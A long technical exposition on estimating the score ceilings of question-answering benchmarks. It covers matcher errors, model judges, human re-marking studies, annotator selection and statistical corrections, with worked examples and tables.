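Of the 493 responses, 50.3% meant the same as a gold answer. Another 20.6% answered questions whose answer key omitted some valid answers, and 15.0% were either more specific or less specific than the gold answer. About 14% involved ambiguous questions or wrong gold answers, which are faults in the benchmark's items rather than the matcher.

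### The two errors a matcher can make

A matcher can reject a correct response or accept a wrong one. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, call these strict and lenient errors. To include matchers that give partial credit, they define the strict error $s$ as the average credit that correct responses lose, and the lenient error $\ell$ as the average credit that wrong responses receive. If a system answers a share $a$ of the sound questions correctly, its score on them is

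$$a(1-s)+(1-a)\,\ell.$$

An answerer who is always right has $a=1$ and scores $1-s$. Lenient errors therefore don't affect the ceiling, but they raise the scores of systems that make mistakes. A matcher that accepted every response would have a ceiling of 100%, but it would also give every system that score, so the benchmark couldn't distinguish between them.

Token F1 makes both errors, and dates show this well. One of Kamalloo and colleagues' questions asks when the 50th star was added to the United States flag, and they accept both "1960" and "July 4, 1960". If the key has only the full date, the scores are:

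| Response | Right? | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 July 1960 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| It was added on July 4, 1960 | yes | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1960 | yes | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1960-07-04 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| July 4, 1959 | no | 0 | 0.67 |

The wrong response, the date of the 49th star, scores higher on F1 than three of the four correct ones. F1 counts every word equally, so a wrong year lowers the score no more than a wrong day. EM doesn't rank the wrong response above the correct ones, but only because it rejects all five.

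A looser matching rule rejects fewer correct answers but can accept more wrong ones. Feng and colleagues had people judge 141 answers that two language models gave to questions from HotpotQA, TriviaQA (a set of trivia questions) and an open version of Natural Questions, in which systems don't receive a page to read. Exact match (EM) rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Containment, which accepts any response that includes a gold answer, rejected 19 correct answers and accepted two wrong ones. It would also accept "1959, not 1960" if the gold answer were "1960".

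A language model can also act as the matcher. This model judge takes the question, the gold answer and the response, and decides whether the response is correct. It can match "4 July 1960" to "1960-07-04", so it should reject fewer correct answers over differences in format. But it may still reject a different answer that is also valid. For a question about Beijing's former name, the gold answer was "Peking", and the automated methods that Kamalloo and colleagues tried marked the correct answer "Jicheng" wrong.

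A judge can also be too lenient with a detailed and confident response. When a model named Jack Nicholson as the winner of the 1975 Oscar for best actor, the automated methods went wrong again, according to the same study, because he won in 1976. (Even this verdict is open to argument, since the 1976 ceremony honoured films from 1975.)

### What people found when they marked the answers again

The problem was well known before chatbots made it worse. At the 2020 EfficientQA competition, human marking raised the scores of question-answering systems by 23% on average, according to Kamalloo and colleagues. In 2022, Bulian and colleagues published BEM, a small language model trained on people's judgments of whether two answers to a SQuAD question are equivalent.

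Kamalloo and colleagues then studied 12 systems on 301 questions from the open version of Natural Questions. Two of them judged each of the 1,490 distinct answers without knowing which system had produced it, and could search the web for evidence. They disagreed on 13.6% of the answers, and a third person settled those cases. Human marking raised the average score by 24 points. Four of the systems show how uneven the increase was:

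| System | EM | Marked by people |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9 | 75.8 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 58.8 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 73.1 |

InstructGPT was an early general-purpose language model that tended to answer in long statements, while DPR and EMDR² are specialised systems that search Wikipedia. Showing InstructGPT 64 questions with their gold answers raised its EM by 21.3 points but its human-marked score by only 4.4. Most of the EM gain therefore came from learning to match the wording of the gold answers. With the examples, InstructGPT had the second-lowest EM of the 12 systems but the highest score from human markers.

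*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) describes a similar exercise with five systems. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 scored 61.8% and Bing's chatbot 65.4% when a program graded their answers by comparing text. People judged about 80% of each system's answers correct.

The rate at which strict matching marks correct answers wrong therefore depends on both the matcher and the style of the answers. A system that answered every question correctly would lose far more points under exact match (EM) if it wrote like InstructGPT prompted without examples than if it wrote like DPR, so the ceiling under EM depends on how brief its answers are.

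### What the gap between EM and F1 reveals

HotpotQA's human scores also show signs of strict marking. The 7.8-point gap between EM and F1 comes entirely from the 164 questions without an exact match, so the average F1 on those questions must be about 0.48.

The 7.8-point gap can be larger or smaller than the credit that correct answers lose under EM. A wrong answer with some of the right words, like "July 4, 1959", adds to the gap. A correct answer with extra words adds only part of the point it lost, and a correct answer that shares no words with the reference answer adds nothing.

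The 676 hand-marked HotpotQA questions from *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* make it possible to check this for machines.

| Model | EM | F1 | Marked by people | F1 minus EM | People minus EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 70.27 | 85.41 | 91.27 | 15.14 | 21.00 |
| BART | 65.98 | 82.12 | 88.31 | 16.14 | 22.33 |

For both models, the gap between EM and F1 is about six points smaller than the number of points lost to correct answers marked wrong. EM rejected 201 of T5's answers, and at least 142 of them were right. These figures may not apply to people, or even to the rest of HotpotQA. Both models received only the relevant paragraphs, and the 676 questions included only those for which another program had produced usable sub-questions. T5's EM was 3.5 points higher on these questions than on the full validation set.

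Some error analyses separate marking failures from real mistakes directly. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Tree-of-thought Reasoning for Answering Knowledge-intensive Complex Questions*, built ProbTree, a system that splits a question into a tree of sub-questions and works upwards from the simplest ones. They read 50 of its errors on each of three multi-hop datasets:

| Cause | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
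|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer marked wrong | 38% | 46% | 46% |
| Faulty annotation | 16% | 16% | 8% |
| Relevant text not found | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Wrong reasoning from the text or sub-answers | 6% | 8% | 14% |
| Question split badly | 16% | 12% | 8% |
| Correct answer found but not chosen | 16% | 6% | 10% |

More than half of the apparent errors on each dataset were due to the marking or the annotation. The first row combines other names for the gold answer with valid answers missing from the key, and Cao and colleagues don't give separate figures for them. With only 50 errors per dataset, the 38% for HotpotQA could easily be anywhere from 25% to 53%, so the differences between datasets in that row mean little. People who sort their own system's errors also have some incentive to blame the marking, although Wei and colleagues attributed a similar share, 42%, to comparable causes in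 their HotpotQA analysis.

These shares of errors give a rough idea of the effect on the whole benchmark. ProbTree's best F1 on HotpotQA was 64.1, so at least 36% of the questions lost some credit. If the 50 errors are typical of those questions, correct answers lost credit on at least 14% of all questions. This estimate reflects how one system words its answers, and a person or a system trained on HotpotQA's gold answers would probably lose less credit on correct answers.

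### A program with more accepted wordings

Benchmark builders can keep marking answers with a fixed program but make it accept more wordings. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, used such a program to mark answers from six companies' models to 41 questions about invented financial documents. The program accepts a text answer if it contains the gold answer or a listed alternative, and a number if it is close enough to the gold number.

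In an audit published in September 2026, Sánchez found that this program still rejected correct answers. It treated "$8.4M" and "$8.4 million" as different amounts, and a date in digits as different from the same date with the month spelled out. It also rejected companies' legal names when the key had their stock-market abbreviations, and some answers with the words in a different order. Adding only these equivalent wordings changed the verdict on 46 of the 1,468 scored attempts (about 3%), always from wrong to right. Those 46 attempts were at ten of the 41 questions.

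Adding accepted wordings can only change an answer's mark from wrong to right, so, as Sánchez points out, the method guarantees that every change goes in that direction. The result therefore doesn't show that the original program was only ever too strict. Each added wording could also let a wrong answer pass. Checking for wrong answers marked right requires reading the answers that the program accepted. Sánchez reviewed 25 of these without knowing which model had written them or what the program had decided, and found no mistakes, but a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of up to about 13%.

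He also reviewed 34 answers that the program had rejected but an automated second marking had accepted. He agreed with the second marking on 30 and found it too lenient on the other four.

Another question had a gold answer that included information the question hadn't asked for. Models from three companies sometimes included it and were marked correct on 12 attempts in total, while models from the other three were never marked correct. The program applied the same rule to every model and would give the same result each time, but that rule favoured models that tended to add detail.

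### How well model judges agree with people

Feng and colleagues compared several kinds of matcher on 998 answers to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Two people looked up the facts for 400 of the answers without seeing the key, and a third settled their disagreements. The results, weighted to represent all 998, show how differently matchers trade the two errors:

| Matcher | Credit lost by correct answers | Credit given to wrong answers |
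|---|---|---|
| EM | 82.1% | 1.0% |
| Token F1 | 66.6% | 6.9% |
| Containment | 28.4% | 5.8% |
| BEM | 15.3% | 39.5% |
| Model judge, yes or no | 19.8% | 2.7% |
| Model judge, five-point scale | 16.1% | 7.1% |
| Model judge with retrieved facts | 8.2% | 7.3% |

EM probably does so badly here because most of the answers came from chat models, which tend to write in sentences. The rates also depend on the mix of answers. Feng and colleagues sampled accepted and rejected answers separately, based on an earlier marking against the key. If their sample has a larger share of rejected answers than systems normally produce, the losses in the first column are too high for ordinary use. The table is better evidence of how the matchers compare than of any benchmark's ceiling.

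The yes-or-no judge still fails to give almost 20% of the credit due for correct answers, mainly because it relies on the key. About 30% of the answers that the earlier marking rejected were factually correct, and they were often rejected because the key was incomplete or out of date.

The last row is FactForm, which Feng and colleagues designed to deal with this. A model searches Wikipedia using only the question, so that the response can't influence the evidence, and writes a short note of what it finds. The judge then fills in a form about the response, and a program turns the form into a score. A match with the key normally gets full credit. If there is no match, the judge relies on the note, or on its own knowledge if the note doesn't settle the matter. FactForm rejects far fewer correct answers than the yes-or-no judge, but it gives wrong answers more credit. The yes-or-no judge was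 more accurate on answers that the earlier marking had accepted, so the extra step helps little when the key is complete.

Other studies report much better agreement because they ask people the easier question of whether a response matches the reference answer. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) checked Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge on 400 short answers from five datasets, including HotpotQA. The judge and two people each compared the responses with the reference answers. The judge agreed with one person on 98.8% of them and with the other on 96.2%, while the two people agreed with each other on 97.5%. The judge therefore applies reference answers about as consistently as people do, but all three can agree on the wrong verdict if a reference answer is wrong or leaves out a valid alternative.

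Scores from a model judge and human raters can also differ widely when the two agree on most answers. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, reports that they agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. The judge rejected 10.8% that people accepted and accepted 0.9% that people rejected, so GPT-4o scored 72.0% with people and 62.1% with the judge. If the disagreements had been split evenly between the two kinds, the scores would have been the same. The judge tended to reject answers that were consistent with the facts but lacked detail.

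Judges can also be too lenient. On open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, *BLUEX v2* (2026) found that the judge's main error was to give credit where people gave none. Those answers are longer, and the judge marks them against a list of criteria instead of one short gold answer, so the result may not apply to HotpotQA. Still, it means a correction for strictness measured on one benchmark can't simply be applied to another.

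Model judges are especially likely to reject valid answers that differ from the key. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, reports that model judges agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other. Yet individual judges rejected 25% to 29% of the answers that people had labelled as different but valid, compared with about 5% of those labelled as correct. The judges also shared about two thirds of their errors, so a vote among them would still leave many of these answers marked wrong.

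## Human mistakes, and why a human score is not a ceiling

Human mistakes lower the human score but not the ceiling. Even so, researchers sometimes treat the human score as the most that any system could get. The argument goes like this:

1. People are the best answerers available for the task.
2. People score H on the benchmark.
3. Therefore, no system can score above H.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if both premises are true. The best people available may still misread a date, lack knowledge a question requires or run out of time. A system that avoids those mistakes will score higher.

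The size of the gap depends on how often people are wrong. Take a matcher with strict error $s$ and lenient error $\ell$, and people who answer a share $a$ of the sound questions correctly. The ceiling on those questions is $1-s$, and the distance from the human score to the ceiling is

$$(1-s)-\big[a(1-s)+(1-a)\,\ell\big]=(1-a)(1-s-\ell).$$

Any reasonable matcher gives correct answers more credit than wrong ones, so $1-s-\ell$ is positive, and the human score is below the ceiling whenever people make mistakes. If correct answers lose 5% of their credit and wrong ones get 2% credit, the ceiling is 95%. People who get 90% of the questions right score 85.7%. If they take more care and get 98% right, they score 93.1% with the same questions, answer key and ceiling.

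The time people spend is one reason for such differences. According to Declerck and colleagues, workers on the first SQuAD were advised to answer five questions in two minutes, or 24 seconds each, while workers on the second version were asked to spend a minute per question. More time might well have raised the first human score without any change to the benchmark.

A high human score is still good evidence of a high ceiling. On two of the SuperGLUE tasks, the majority answer of five workers matched the gold answer on every question in a sample of 100, so few of those gold answers can be wrong. A low score is harder to interpret. On MultiRC, a SuperGLUE task in which people judge whether each proposed answer to a question is correct, four native speakers had an F1 of 81.8 by majority vote. The best system in Declerck and colleagues' comparison had 89.6, so 81.8 wasn't the ceiling. But carelessness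 can't explain all the points the human group lost, because the answer key is inconsistent. For a question about what changes an object's motion, it accepts "Mass of the object" and rejects "The object's mass".

People can also score above the ceiling if they make the same mistakes as the answer key. Suppose 10 of 100 gold answers repeat a popular misconception and the matcher is perfect. Someone who is always right scores 90%, which is the ceiling. People who get 98% of the other 90 questions right and answer with the misconception on 8 of the 10 score 96.2%. A human score therefore isn't guaranteed to be a minimum for the ceiling, though it is closer to a minimum than a maximum.

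### Which people are the best available

The first premise depends on who took the test. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave questions from nine datasets to more than 420 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They compared the most common answer of up to three people with the most common of 20 answers from GPT-5-mini. Four of the datasets show how much the comparison varies:

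| Dataset | Questions | People, majority | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 180 | 81.7% | 98.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| Hidden Agenda (spotting deception) | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% |

The human score of 12.5% in the third row is clearly not the ceiling of Humanity's Last Exam, because the participants weren't specialists and most of the questions require one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that using experts could change the result considerably. The human score of 81.7% on SimpleQA Verified can't be taken as the ceiling either, though this is less obvious. A model matched 177 of the 180 gold answers, so the ceiling there is close to 100% unless the model had learned wrong gold answers from its training data, which is possible because the questions are public.

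People lead on Hidden Agenda by a single question. Across all the datasets except SimpleQA Verified, the people's majority answer scored 49.9%, one person's answers averaged 43.5%, and GPT-5-mini scored 68.9%. Part of the gap between the majority answer and GPT-5-mini comes from the voting, since the model's vote of 20 is more likely to cancel out random errors than the people's vote of three.

The model's score isn't a ceiling either. On 8.9% of the questions, the people were right and the model was wrong. Someone who chose the correct answer whenever either the people or the model had it would have scored about 78%, nine points above the model. A few of those human answers will have been lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, but probably not most.

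### Choosing and training annotators

Researchers can also change the human score by training people or by deciding whose answers to count. *See What LLMs Cannot Answer* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports three scores for the English-programme undergraduates who annotated SC-G4, a benchmark of 1,835 questions written by GPT-4 and meant to expose the model's weaknesses. The scores measure how well the students judged whether GPT-4's answers were right, not how well they could answer the questions themselves.

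| Stage | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt, before training | 20 | 81.00% |
| Test after practice, all five people | 100 | 90.20% |
| Same test, without the person who failed | 100 | 92.50% |
| First round of real annotation, against the final version | 1,835 | 96.73% |

The 81% is probably the average of the five people's scores, although Chen and colleagues describe it as a majority vote. A majority vote on 20 questions can only score a multiple of 5%, but five people give 100 answers, which can average 81%. If so, the average rose by 9.2 points between the first attempt and the test. Practice probably explains much of the rise, although the test questions were different and may have been easier.

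The next 2.3 points came purely from leaving out the fifth person, not from anyone getting better at the task. The two averages for the test imply that this person scored 81%, below the pass mark of 90%.

The last figure, 96.73%, instead compares the annotators' first round of work with the benchmark's labels after checking and revision, and it implies that 60 of the 1,835 judgments changed. The reviewers read a random 10% of the annotations and had an annotator redo the whole set if more than 5% of that person's work was unsatisfactory. Any mistake they missed stayed in the final labels and counts as correct. The figure therefore partly depends on how thoroughly the reviewers checked, and the annotators' true accuracy could be lower.

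Selection also affected the human scores for HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue in the study that measured all three with the same workers. Fifteen people took the qualifying round, which required each of them to find the answer and the supporting paragraphs for at least 25 questions. Only those who scored above 75 on both tasks, on all three datasets, could continue, and seven did. The HotpotQA score of 84.5 F1 comes from these seven people, and a score for all 15 would almost certainly have been lower.

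A short qualifying test also excludes some capable people by chance. If the test has 25 questions and a pass mark of 75%, someone who gets 80% of questions right in the long run will get fewer than 19 right, and fail, about 22% of the time. Requiring people to pass on several measures makes such failures more likely.

There is no standard pass mark. For the SuperGLUE task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, workers needed only 65% on 20 practice questions. For six other tasks, workers had to do at least as well in training as the median worker. All these tests compare workers' answers with gold answers, so they select partly for agreement with the gold answers. This helps find careful workers, but if the gold answers contain systematic errors, the tests will also favour people who make the same errors.

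Low pay may also reduce human scores. Declerck and colleagues found that pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour across the SuperGLUE tasks, with no rate stated for MultiRC. They suggest that low pay could explain part of the systems' lead over humans on the task that paid $3.60. This is plausible, but the tasks differ in many other ways, and nobody ran the same task at two rates of pay.

### A human score that its own creators call too low

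Fernandez, Scarlatos and Lan (2024), in *SYLLABUSQA*, came close to treating a human score as a ceiling. Their benchmark has 5,078 questions about university courses, such as when the office hours are. Crowd workers wrote the gold answers from 63 syllabuses. An experienced college instructor answered about a fifth of the test questions, and a program compared the instructor's answers with the gold answers. Fernandez and colleagues call the result an estimated upper bound for any approach, but add that it underestimates human performance, because the crowd workers didn't know the courses and could miss things in long documents.

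The paper's own results include scores above this bound. On recall, the share of the gold answer's facts that a response includes, GPT-4 with a search tool scored 72.8% and people scored 66.4%. A smaller model trained on the benchmark's own answers also did slightly better than people on two measures of wording similarity, though it was tested on all the questions and the instructor on only some of them. People scored much higher on precision, the share of a response's facts that the gold answer supports, with 70.7% against 45.6% for GPT-4.

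Fernandez and colleagues attribute the low human score mostly to the workers who wrote the gold answers. If a worker left a relevant fact out of a gold answer, the instructor lost precision by including it, and so would a perfect answerer. When they checked a sample of gold answers by hand, 77% contained everything relevant and 7% were poor in this respect. Even a perfect answerer would therefore lose some of the points between the human score and 100%. The rest of the gap comes from differences in wording and judgment and from any mistakes the instructor made, and the score doesn't show how much each contributes.

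### Comparing a model with people when the true answers are unknown

If the answer key consists of human labels, scoring a model against it can't directly show whether the model is more accurate than people, because the model loses a point whenever it gets right an item that the human labelers got wrong. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* offers a way to make this comparison for classification tasks, where people and models choose from the same short list of labels and each item has one true but unknown label.

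The first step is to limit how accurate the people could be. Let $\ell_i$ be the label from annotator $i$, $\ell_\star$ the true label and $K$ the number of annotators. Their average accuracy satisfies

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}P(\ell_i=\ell_\star)\;\le\;U=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}P(\ell_i=\ell_j)}.$$

Two people who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. The bound relies on the assumption that when one person is right, another is at least as likely as usual to be right. This is reasonable because an item that is easy for one person tends to be easy for others. The chance that both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies. Averaged over all pairs, the square of the average accuracy is at most the average agreement, so the average accuracy is at most the square root of the average agreement, which is $U$.

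The second step is to find a minimum for the model's accuracy. Let $\ell_M$ be the model's label and $\ell_G$ the people's combined label, usually a majority vote. Then

$$L=P(\ell_M=\ell_G)\;\le\;P(\ell_M=\ell_\star),$$

which means that the model's true accuracy is at least as high as its score against the vote. This isn't always true, and subtracting one side from the other shows what it requires:

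$$P(\ell_M=\ell_\star)-L=P(\text{model right, vote wrong})-P(\text{model repeats the vote's mistake}).$$

The theory assumes that on items where the vote is wrong, the model is more likely to give the true label than any particular wrong one. Under that assumption, the difference can't be negative. If $L$ is also greater than $U$, the model is more accurate than the average annotator, though it may still be less accurate than the best annotator or the vote.

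The paper applies this to SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Five annotators labelled each of the 10,000 test pairs, and their agreement gives $U=90.4\%$. The model SemBERT matched the combined label on 91.9% of the pairs, so under the assumptions it was more accurate than the average annotator.

$U$ is higher than it needs to be because the sum pairs each annotator with themselves and counts that as perfect agreement. Leaving out those pairs lowers it to 87.9%, which implies that two different annotators agreed on about 77% of the items. This lower figure isn't a guaranteed limit when annotators differ in skill. If one person is always right and another guesses between two labels, they agree half the time, and the formula gives 70.7%, which is below their average accuracy of 75%.

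The simpler limit based on how often people disagree avoids the problem because it needs no assumption about how their mistakes are related. With disagreement on 23% of the items, average accuracy is at most about 88.6%, which for SNLI is a lower limit than $U$. The limit on human accuracy is therefore fairly secure, provided each pair has one true label.

The assumption about the model is much less secure. The paper tests it on pictures of coloured shapes, in which people and vision models had to find the most common colour or shape and a program supplied the true answer. When the vote got the shape wrong, the weaker of two models was right 57.9% of the time. With 100 pictures in the test, that percentage is consistent with 11 right out of 19. The stronger model did much better, and on colours both models were right every time the vote was wrong. But these models learned from computer-generated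 pictures, apparently without human labels. A language model that learns from people's labels has far more opportunity to pick up their mistakes.

Suppose a large group answers 100 yes-or-no questions. On 80 ordinary questions, each person is right 95% of the time. The other 20 are trick questions, which each person gets wrong 75% of the time. Suppose also that a model was trained on similar votes.

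| | Ordinary questions (80) | Trick questions (20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person right, on average | 76 | 5 | 81 |
| Majority vote right | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Model right | 77 | 1 | 78 |
| Model matches the vote | 77 | 19 | 96 |

Two people agree on 84.9% of these questions on average, so $U$ is 92.1%. The model matches the vote on 96%, so it is wrongly classed as better than the average person under this method. It is right on 78% of the questions, and the average person is right on 81%. The limit on people's accuracy holds, but the supposed minimum for the model is 18 points too high.

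*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* recommends collecting a small set of reliable labels to test the assumptions. The most useful items to label are those on which the model and the vote agree, because any shared mistakes would be among them. Auditing only the disagreements would miss all 19 trick questions that the model got wrong.

HotpotQA doesn't fit the theory well. Most of its answers are free text, so two people can disagree without either being wrong. Its yes-or-no questions would fit, but each has only one worker's gold answer, so researchers would first have to collect more answers.

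### What a human score is good for

A human score doesn't have to be a ceiling to be useful. If a company is deciding whether a model should do work it now pays people to do, the relevant comparison is with those people, working at their usual speed and making their usual mistakes. Removing every slip from the human score would make the comparison less realistic. A human score also helps show how hard a task is. A system's 70% means something different on a test where untrained adults score 95% than on one where they score 12%.

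The choice of people should then depend on the purpose. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, using the same instructions, response format and tools for both. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems design and interpret experiments, needs specialists instead. Its creators recruited 24 people with research experience in the relevant fields and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline. This baseline is demanding, but it is again a best-of-several score, so it would tend to rise if more people attempted each task.

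These two baselines could differ enormously on the same task and both be legitimate human scores, so readers need to know how researchers obtained a score to interpret it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part and any important differences between their test and the model's. If the human summary figure is neither an average nor the same measure as the model's, developers must also justify it. HotpotQA's human score, which keeps the best match for each question, would need such a justification. If there is no human baseline, the standard asks developers to explain why and provide another reference point, such as expert judgment.

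Declerck and colleagues ask for still more detail, including annotators' backgrounds, pay, training and instructions. They also want benchmark creators to train and pay people well enough to bring out their best work, since developers put so much effort into improving the systems. In 2023 they concluded that the evidence established neither that systems had superhuman language understanding nor that people were still better. Much stronger models have appeared since then, and their leads on some tests are now too large to depend on small differences in how people were scored.

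Their most useful recommendation for studying ceilings is to publish each person's answers. Other researchers can then recalculate the human score as an average, a vote or a best-of-several score, and re-mark the answers if someone corrects the key. They can also look for errors in the key, starting with questions on which careful people gave the same answer and were marked wrong.

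## Adding the losses into a ceiling estimate

Faulty items and failed matches both lower the ceiling. Adding their percentages would slightly overstate the loss, because a perfect answerer who has lost a point to a wrong gold answer can't lose it again to the matcher. A formula that combines them uses five shares, each between 0 and 1:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $e$ | The share of questions that are faulty |
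| $a$ | True accuracy, the share of sound questions that the system answers correctly |
| $r$ | The chance that the matcher accepts a correct response to a sound question |
| $f$ | The chance that it accepts a wrong response to a sound question |
| $m$ | The chance that the system's response matches the key on a faulty item |

The matcher's strict error is therefore $1-r$, and its lenient error is $f$. If answers can earn partial credit, then $r$, $f$ and $m$ are average credits instead of chances.

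On the sound questions, which make up $1-e$ of the benchmark, the matcher's two errors affect the score as before. The faulty items add $e\,m$, so the expected score is

$$S=(1-e)\big[a\,r+(1-a)f\big]+e\,m.$$

Setting $a=1$ gives the ceiling:

$$C=(1-e)\,r+e\,m.$$

In the second formula, $m$ is the perfect answerer's chance of matching the key on a faulty item, which may be very different from a particular system's. Suppose that 6% of the questions are faulty. Half of these have a wrong gold answer, which the perfect answerer never matches, and the other half have two equally defensible answers, so the perfect answerer matches the key half the time. Then $m$ is 0.25. If the matcher accepts 95% of correct responses,

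$$C=0.94\times 0.95+0.06\times 0.25=0.893+0.015=0.908.$$

The ceiling is 90.8%. Faulty items account for 4.5 of the missing 9.2 points and failed matches for the other 4.7.

For HotpotQA, 6% is a plausible guess at $e$, since one small check found 2% of questions unanswerable and another found 4% with wrong or ambiguous answers. But 95% is probably too high for exact match. On the hand-marked HotpotQA questions, exact match accepted only about 77% of the T5 model's correct answers. For a perfect answerer who worded answers as T5 does, the ceiling would be about 74%.

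### Earlier versions of the correction

The part of the formula that deals with the matcher is much older than question-answering benchmarks. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that mark answers. A correct answer takes the place of a patient with the condition, and an accepted answer takes the place of a positive test. Solving the formula for true accuracy gives

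$$a=\frac{S_{\text{sound}}-f}{r-f},\qquad S_{\text{sound}}=\frac{S-e\,m}{1-e}.$$

The first equation is Rogan and Gladen's. The second removes the faulty items, which their setting didn't have.

Lee and colleagues also work out when an imperfect judge scores a system too high. A weak system gives many wrong answers, so it gains more from wrong answers the judge accepts than it loses from correct answers the judge rejects. The reverse is true of a strong system. If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, the score is too high for systems with a true accuracy below 75% and too low for those above it.

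The correction becomes unreliable when $r$ and $f$ are close, because it divides by their difference. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large mark biology answers from two other models. The difference was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's, and dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the score by about 11. The judge and the subject were the same in both cases, so a model judge's $r$ and $f$, like those of exact match, depend on which model's answers it marks.

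Researchers testing classifiers also had to deal with wrong labels. In *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, Lam and Stork (2003) assumed that the rate of labelling mistakes was known and that the classifier's mistakes were independent of them. They also derived limits on the true error rate for cases where the mistakes aren't independent.

Those limits can be wide. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, give the example of a spam filter that is wrong on 0.5% of emails, tested with labels that are wrong on 6%. The filter's measured error can be anywhere from 5.5%, if every email it gets wrong also has a wrong label, to 6.5%, if the filter and the labels are never wrong on the same email. The error is lower when the mistakes overlap because there are only two possible labels, so the filter's wrong answer matches the wrong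 label and is counted as correct.

*Testing the accuracy of automated classification systems using only expert ratings* (Lehner, 2014) gives a formula that includes this kind of accidental credit, with a term close to $e\,m$. If there are $N$ categories and every wrong one is equally likely, a system and key that are both wrong will match with probability $1/(N-1)$. A match is certain with two categories and has a probability of about 7% with 16. Most HotpotQA answers are free text, so two people or systems should rarely give the same wrong answer by chance. If they often do, their mistakes probably have a common cause.

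### A worked trial

The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers draw 100 questions at random, have people answer them through sub-tasks, and mark the final answers by exact match. Of these answers, 82 match. A second person reads the other 18 and sorts them by the cause of the mismatch.

| Result | Questions | Points for a perfect answerer, exact match | Points for a perfect answerer, fair matcher |
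|---|---|---|---|
| Marked correct | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| Human mistake | 5 | about 5 | 5 |
| Failed match | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Faulty item | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | about 87 | 93 |

The human score is 82%. The ceiling is about 87% under exact match and about 93% with a matcher that accepts every correct wording.

The 87% is approximate because a perfect answerer could also lose some of the five points to wording. The matcher accepted 82 of the 88 correct answers people gave to sound questions, so $r$ is 0.932. The formula then gives 0.93 × 0.932 = 86.7%, with $m=0$ because the seven faulty items include only those that cost a point. A question with two defensible answers is counted among the 82 if the person's answer matched the key.

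A sample of 100 questions gives only a rough estimate of the ceiling. With seven faulty items in the sample, the 95% interval for the fault rate is 3.4% to 13.7%, so the ceiling with a fair matcher could be anywhere from 86% to 97%. Under exact match, a perfect answerer would lose the point on 13 questions, and the interval for the ceiling is 79% to 92%. Narrowing that interval to two points either way would take about 1,100 questions.

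Researchers can instead estimate $e$, $r$ and $m$ in separate studies. The variance of the ceiling is then approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(C)\approx(r-m)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(e)+(1-e)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(r)+e^2\,\mathrm{Var}(m).$$

If the earlier ceiling of 90.8% came from estimating $e$ on 100 questions, $r$ on 100 correct responses and $m$ on six faulty items, its 95% range would be about 85% to 96%. The estimate of $m$ is by far the least certain of the three but contributes least to the range, because $m$ affects only 6% of the questions. Testing the matcher on more correct responses would narrow the range most.

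Lee and colleagues build their intervals for true accuracy in a similar way, from the uncertainty in both the test score and a sample of answers that people have marked. They also adjust small counts. If a judge accepts all 20 correct answers in the sample, they calculate the interval using an acceptance rate of 21 out of 22 instead of 100%.

These intervals cover only the error from sampling questions. The people who check the questions can also be wrong, as happened with RVL-CDIP, a benchmark in which systems sort 400,000 scanned pages from tobacco lawsuits into 16 categories. Larson and Leach (2026, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*) first estimated from a sample of 16,000 training pages that 8.1% of the labels were wrong, with a sampling error of about 0.4 points. When they reviewed every page, they found that 8.97% of the training labels were wrong. They suggest that reviewers who see a whole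 category notice patterns they would miss in a sample, such as press releases filed under both news articles and presentations.

The method of estimation can matter even more. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates how well any model could predict the emotions that annotators see in a text. One model had an error of 38.2% on the GoEmotions dataset. A conservative method estimates that about 39% of that error is unavoidable for any model, while another method estimates that practically all of it is. The paper recommends reporting a range instead of a single ceiling.

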